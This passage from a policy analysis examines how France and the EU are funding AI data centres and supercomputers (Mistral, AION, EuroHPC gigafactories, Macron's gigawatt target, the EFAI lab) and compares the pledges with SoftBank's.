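Bank loans let Mistral buy chips without selling more shares to American investors. But banks expect Mistral to repay them with money from its customers, so it can't expand much faster than its sales unless somebody else takes the risk.

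### What Europe has, and what it has ordered

Governments own most of the other large European machines. They buy them together through EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body. The table lists the main projects relevant to France.

| Project | Size | Owner or backers | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Bruyères-le-Châtel | 44 MW | Mistral, with bank loans | Nvidia | 2026 |
| Mistral's share of Fouju | Up to 200 MW | Mistral as customer, on a campus that MGX controls | Nobody named | Early 2028 at the soonest |
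| AION, a bid for an EU gigafactory | At least 100,000 chips | Eight French companies, with public aid if they win | Probably American | No date |
| JUPITER, Germany | Among the world's ten most powerful | EuroHPC and German public bodies | Nvidia | In service |
| Alice Recoque, France | Exascale | EuroHPC and partner states | AMD | 2027 |
| LUMI-AI, Finland | €388 million | EuroHPC and six countries | AMD | Ordered by August 2026 |

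An exascale machine can do a billion billion calculations a second. Alice Recoque will be Europe's second exascale machine, after JUPITER, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* that Bull, now owned by the French state, will build LUMI-AI with European cooling and European links between the chips. The chips come from AMD, an American rival of Nvidia.

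Public supercomputers are a poor substitute for a commercial data centre. The EU's "AI factories" give researchers and start-ups time on them to develop and train models, according to Science|Business, a European research-policy news service. But a company that runs a chatbot for millions of people needs continuous access to its machines, which it would struggle to get on a supercomputer shared with other users, such as climate scientists.

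The EU's larger plan is to build "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. The European Commission opened the bidding on 30 July 2026, offering €10 billion of public money and hoping for €20 billion more from private investors. Each gigafactory would be roughly four times as powerful as each of the 19 AI data centres the EU runs now, so seven would add more than their combined power.

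AION is the French candidate. Its members are the investment firm Ardian, the consultancies Artefact and Capgemini, Bull, EDF, the telecoms groups Iliad and Orange, and Iliad's cloud business Scaleway. In its announcement, published by EDF, the group promises Europe "complete control over the AI value chain", from hardware to open-source software. That promise seems hard to keep with American chips, but the group's members could supply nearly everything else, including the electricity, the servers, the cloud service and some of the capital.

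AION's bid is reportedly about €10 billion. If the EU shared €30 billion equally among seven sites, each would get about €4.3 billion, less than half the amount of the bid. AION would therefore have to raise much more private money than the Commission's average implies, or build in stages.

### Macron's gigawatt

On 15 November Macron set a target of 1 GW of computing capacity for Europe by the end of 2028. He said it would let Mistral "stay in the competition, or even go further", and he wanted part of the capacity reserved for European companies. He put the cost at about €50 billion over five years, according to Njeh's (2026) report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, *IA : Macron veut doter l'Europe d'un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*.

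Macron allowed just over two years to build the capacity but five to find the €50 billion, so some of the money would arrive almost three years after the capacity is due. Perhaps he expects developers to borrow first and repay later, or the sum includes running costs and replacement chips.

Slow grid connections make the deadline even harder to meet. Even a fast-track connection in France takes three or four years, so a site that joined the queue now would miss it. Most of the gigawatt would have to come from sites that already have power or will soon get it. Fouju is due to receive 240 MW by the end of 2027, and Mistral's existing reservation could use most of that. If Macron counts that reservation, his target includes computing capacity that was already planned when he set it.

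The target is for the whole of Europe, so he has more sites to choose from, but meeting it would still add the equivalent of about two-thirds of all the data-centre capacity France had at the end of 2025.

### Why does Macron's gigawatt cost three times as much as SoftBank's?

SoftBank's pledge works out at about €15 billion per gigawatt and Macron's at €50 billion. The difference is almost certainly because Macron's figure includes chips and systems, which SoftBank's leaves out.

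Digital Realty estimates that a gigawatt of capacity requires €10 billion for the data centre and €40 billion for the clients' hardware and software. The sum of €50 billion matches Macron's total, and SoftBank's Ohio project comes close to it.

| | Sum per GW | What it probably buys |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, first phase in France | €14.5bn | Buildings, electrical equipment, cooling, perhaps a few chips |
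| SoftBank, Ohio | €43bn | The same, with chips and new power plants |
| Macron's target | €50bn | Buildings, chips and systems |

SoftBank's "up to €75 billion" is 50% more than Macron's €50 billion, but it would build five times the capacity, most of it empty until tenants installed their own equipment. At Macron's price of €50 billion per gigawatt, a fully equipped 5 GW would cost €250 billion.

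Owning a data-centre building brings little control, which also matters for how Europe should spend its money. If Europeans spent €15 billion on a gigawatt of buildings and rented them to Amazon, they would be landlords in SoftBank's position, with little more say over the service. They would get more independence by renting space from a foreign landlord and installing their own chips, though the chips are the expensive part.

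### What did the December summit commit?

Macron and Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, hosted the Tech Creators summit at the Élysée on 2 December 2026. The eight companies that took part as "Tech Creators" were Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. According to the Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026), the summit aimed to help European technology grow to a new scale and to launch concrete projects.

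Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that the companies pledged to work together on projects to speed up AI development in Europe. The largest figure from the summit was €150 billion a year, but Euronews' *Sommet des Tech Creators à Paris* (2026) presents it as a forecast that the projects could generate "up to" that amount. Nobody has promised to spend that money. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reports that Macron was still asking for more public and private investment the next day.

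Governments made a more definite commitment with the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission on the day of the summit. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) explains that they will pool public computing capacity with private investment. The laboratory will start with more than €1 billion and should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

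Private partners account for most of this. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) puts their commitments at €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. The governments mainly contribute computing time. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) reports 100 million chip-hours a year, but this figure needs better confirmation because AI agents write the site's articles and no person checks them before publication. If the figure is right, EFAI would have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running continuously, a ninth of one gigafactory.

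The states may be lending time on machines they have already bought. If the remaining €200 million or so had to pay for five years of computing, that would be 40 cents per chip-hour, which is very cheap for advanced chips.

EFAI does little to address who owns France's data centres. It will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, and publish its research openly. That might help Europe depend less on American models in the 2030s, but a French hospital that needs computing capacity in 2028 will have to find it elsewhere.

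EFAI may also begin work about a year late. CFG, a Brussels think tank, wrote earlier that France, Germany and the Commission would launch a "European Frontier AI Initiative" in the first quarter of 2026, and called it the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative. EFAI is likely the same project under a new name.

### Are the European promises any firmer?

Critics faulted SoftBank for announcing a maximum figure, relying on other people's money and naming no tenants. The European plans are no better on these points, and several are worse.

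| Plan | Headline | Ceiling or condition | Firmest part so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank in France | €75bn | "Up to"; needs lenders and tenants | Son's spoken promise of about €45bn |
| Macron's gigawatt | €50bn | Governments and investors have yet to provide it | None |
| EU gigafactories | €30bn | "Up to" seven sites; two-thirds private | About €1bn |
| InvestAI | €200bn | €150bn of it private | The private backers give no details |
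| IPCEI-AI, joint industrial projects | Over €10bn | 19 countries plan to fund it | No breakdown announced |
| EFAI | Over €1bn | Spread over five years | €800m of private commitments |
| LUMI-AI | €388m | None | EuroHPC has ordered it |

The EU's AI gigafactory programme has a headline total of €30 billion, made up of €10 billion in public money and €20 billion in private money that the Commission expects to follow. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* explains that the public money depends on matching funds from member states. Stan (2026) noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that only about €1 billion, or about 3% of the total, was committed when bidding opened.

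InvestAI, which the Commission announced in February 2025, is even vaguer. Its private €150 billion comes from a group of about 70 companies called the EU AI Champions Initiative. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked for details, a spokeswoman said only that "the key capital allocators stand ready". General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, leads the group, so this European alternative to foreign funding relies partly on Americans to organise it.

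The IPCEI-AI plan, which *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) described in September, is meant to build a European AI ecosystem around industrial technology. It may produce useful software for factories without adding much computing capacity.

Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, finds that the EU has tended to hit its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market for it, and to miss them when it relies on private investors. LUMI-AI fits the first case and the gigafactories probably fit the second. Gupta's main worry is the proposed €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which also depends on private money.

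Macron has also mentioned a technology sovereignty fund, without giving an amount, and wants to defend his computing strategy in EU budget negotiations. He may mean the next seven-year budget, which all 27 governments have to agree on before it begins in 2028, the year of his deadline.

One advantage of European public funding is that a failed tender is easier to examine than a failed private plan. The Commission has to publish rules and choose winners, and members of parliament can ask what happened to the money, whereas SoftBank does not have to explain itself to the French public.

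### Who would lend the money, and who would use the computers?

If governments borrowed the whole €50 billion at 3.5%, they would pay about €1.75 billion a year in interest. France could spread the cost of its share over many years, as it does for railways, but taxpayers might well still be paying for the first generation of chips when the second generation needed replacing.

Private European money is also scarce. McNeil reports that the United States attracts most of the world's private investment in AI. Venture capital is poorly suited to funding most computing capacity anyway, because venture investors want small companies that may grow a hundredfold, and a data centre earns a steady rent at best. Banks, insurers and pension funds are better suited to it, but they would ask a European developer who has signed a lease, just as they ask SoftBank.

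If a gigawatt of computing capacity contains €40 billion of hardware and software that lasts five years, customers would have to pay about €8 billion a year just to replace it, not counting electricity, staff or interest. European companies spend a lot on computing, but mostly with American providers. A Commission report in June listed the five largest cloud providers in the EU, all of them American, and predicted that businesses and public authorities would continue to rely on them.

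A European owner with empty buildings would then have to let them to a hyperscaler, which would defeat the purpose, or lose money. The eight companies at the Paris summit could do more to prevent this than almost anyone, because Airbus, BMW and Siemens are large customers as well as technology companies. A ten-year contract from them to buy European computing would help a bank lend to Mistral or AION, but their pledge to work together gives a lender nothing to rely on.

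Public money would not end Europe's dependence on American chips either. Mistral and JUPITER use Nvidia's, and LUMI-AI will use AMD's. Since chips are the largest cost, a big part of Macron's €50 billion would go to the United States. Europe would gain more control in return, but the US government could still prevent it from reaching the gigawatt by blocking chip exports before 2028.

Europe has some leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that chipmakers need to print the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Withholding those machines would also hurt Europe, so the threat is more useful as a deterrent than as something to carry out.

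### Between SoftBank's money and Europe's own

France could also accept foreign-funded data centres and try to get more from them. The four most discussed options would each cost the state far less than €50 billion.

Macron now supports reserving part of Europe's computing capacity for European companies, and Chatelain's proposed permit would require access for a range of models and uses. If France reserved a fifth of SoftBank's first phase, European companies would get about 620 MW of space and avoid about €9 billion in upfront building costs, at SoftBank's price.

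European customers would still need about €25 billion of hardware to fill the 620 MW. If they couldn't afford it, SoftBank would have empty space, and its lenders would object long before then. It would be more practical to give European customers a right of first refusal, with, say, 18 months to sign for the space at the market rent before SoftBank could let it to anyone. France would have to ask for this early, because it loses most of its bargaining power once RTE has signed a grid agreement.

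*Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source* (Lellouche, 2026) reports that Macron urged buyers to "prefer European tech" in a June speech, a few days after the American ban on Anthropic's newest models. The National Rally's Aurélien Lopez-Liguori had asked for a European preference in public purchasing the year before, so the idea has support beyond Macron's camp.

Government orders from European providers address the shortage of customers directly, and they fit Gupta's finding that guaranteed markets work. A ministry that signed a long contract with Mistral would be spending money it had to spend on computing anyway. But public bodies might pay more for a weaker service, and EU rules currently stop them from favouring European suppliers. Government orders are also unlikely to use a gigawatt of computing capacity by themselves, so they would mainly help European providers get large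 enough to win private customers.

**European stakes in joint ventures.** Bpifrance has a stake in the joint venture at Fouju, and Sesterce has one at Le Bosquel. Denmark offers a more European version. Tech.eu's *Denmark backs sovereign AI ambitions with €67M investment in Gefion operator DCAI* (2026) reports that in November the country backed a €67 million investment in DCAI, which runs the Gefion supercomputer, and that the Danish IT company Netcompany joined the state investment fund EIFO and the Novo Nordisk Foundation as a shareholder. The owners want to open the machine to more businesses and public institutions. The model is neat but very small, as €67 million would pay for little more than 1 MW at Macron's price.

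A stake in SoftBank's project would be affordable by comparison. If lenders covered 80% of the first phase, a quarter of the remaining equity would cost about €2.25 billion. In return, France could ask for a seat on the board and a say in choosing tenants. But as a minority shareholder it could be outvoted, and it would share the first losses if the buildings stayed empty. It would therefore give up part of the main advantage of foreign ownership, which is that foreign investors bear those losses.

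The state could give projects with European users priority in the queue for grid connections. This would cost the budget almost nothing, and developers value it more than a subsidy. It would also address Chatelain's complaint that officials show no preference for such projects. French companies can already get this kind of help, as Iliad did with its fast-track site at Montereau.

UFE objects to ranking customers by type, and a foreign developer could challenge the preference as discrimination. The state would also have to check who actually uses the site, because a French property company could otherwise obtain a grid connection and sell it to a hyperscaler. Tying the connection to signed contracts with European customers would prevent that, but few developers have such contracts when they first apply for power.
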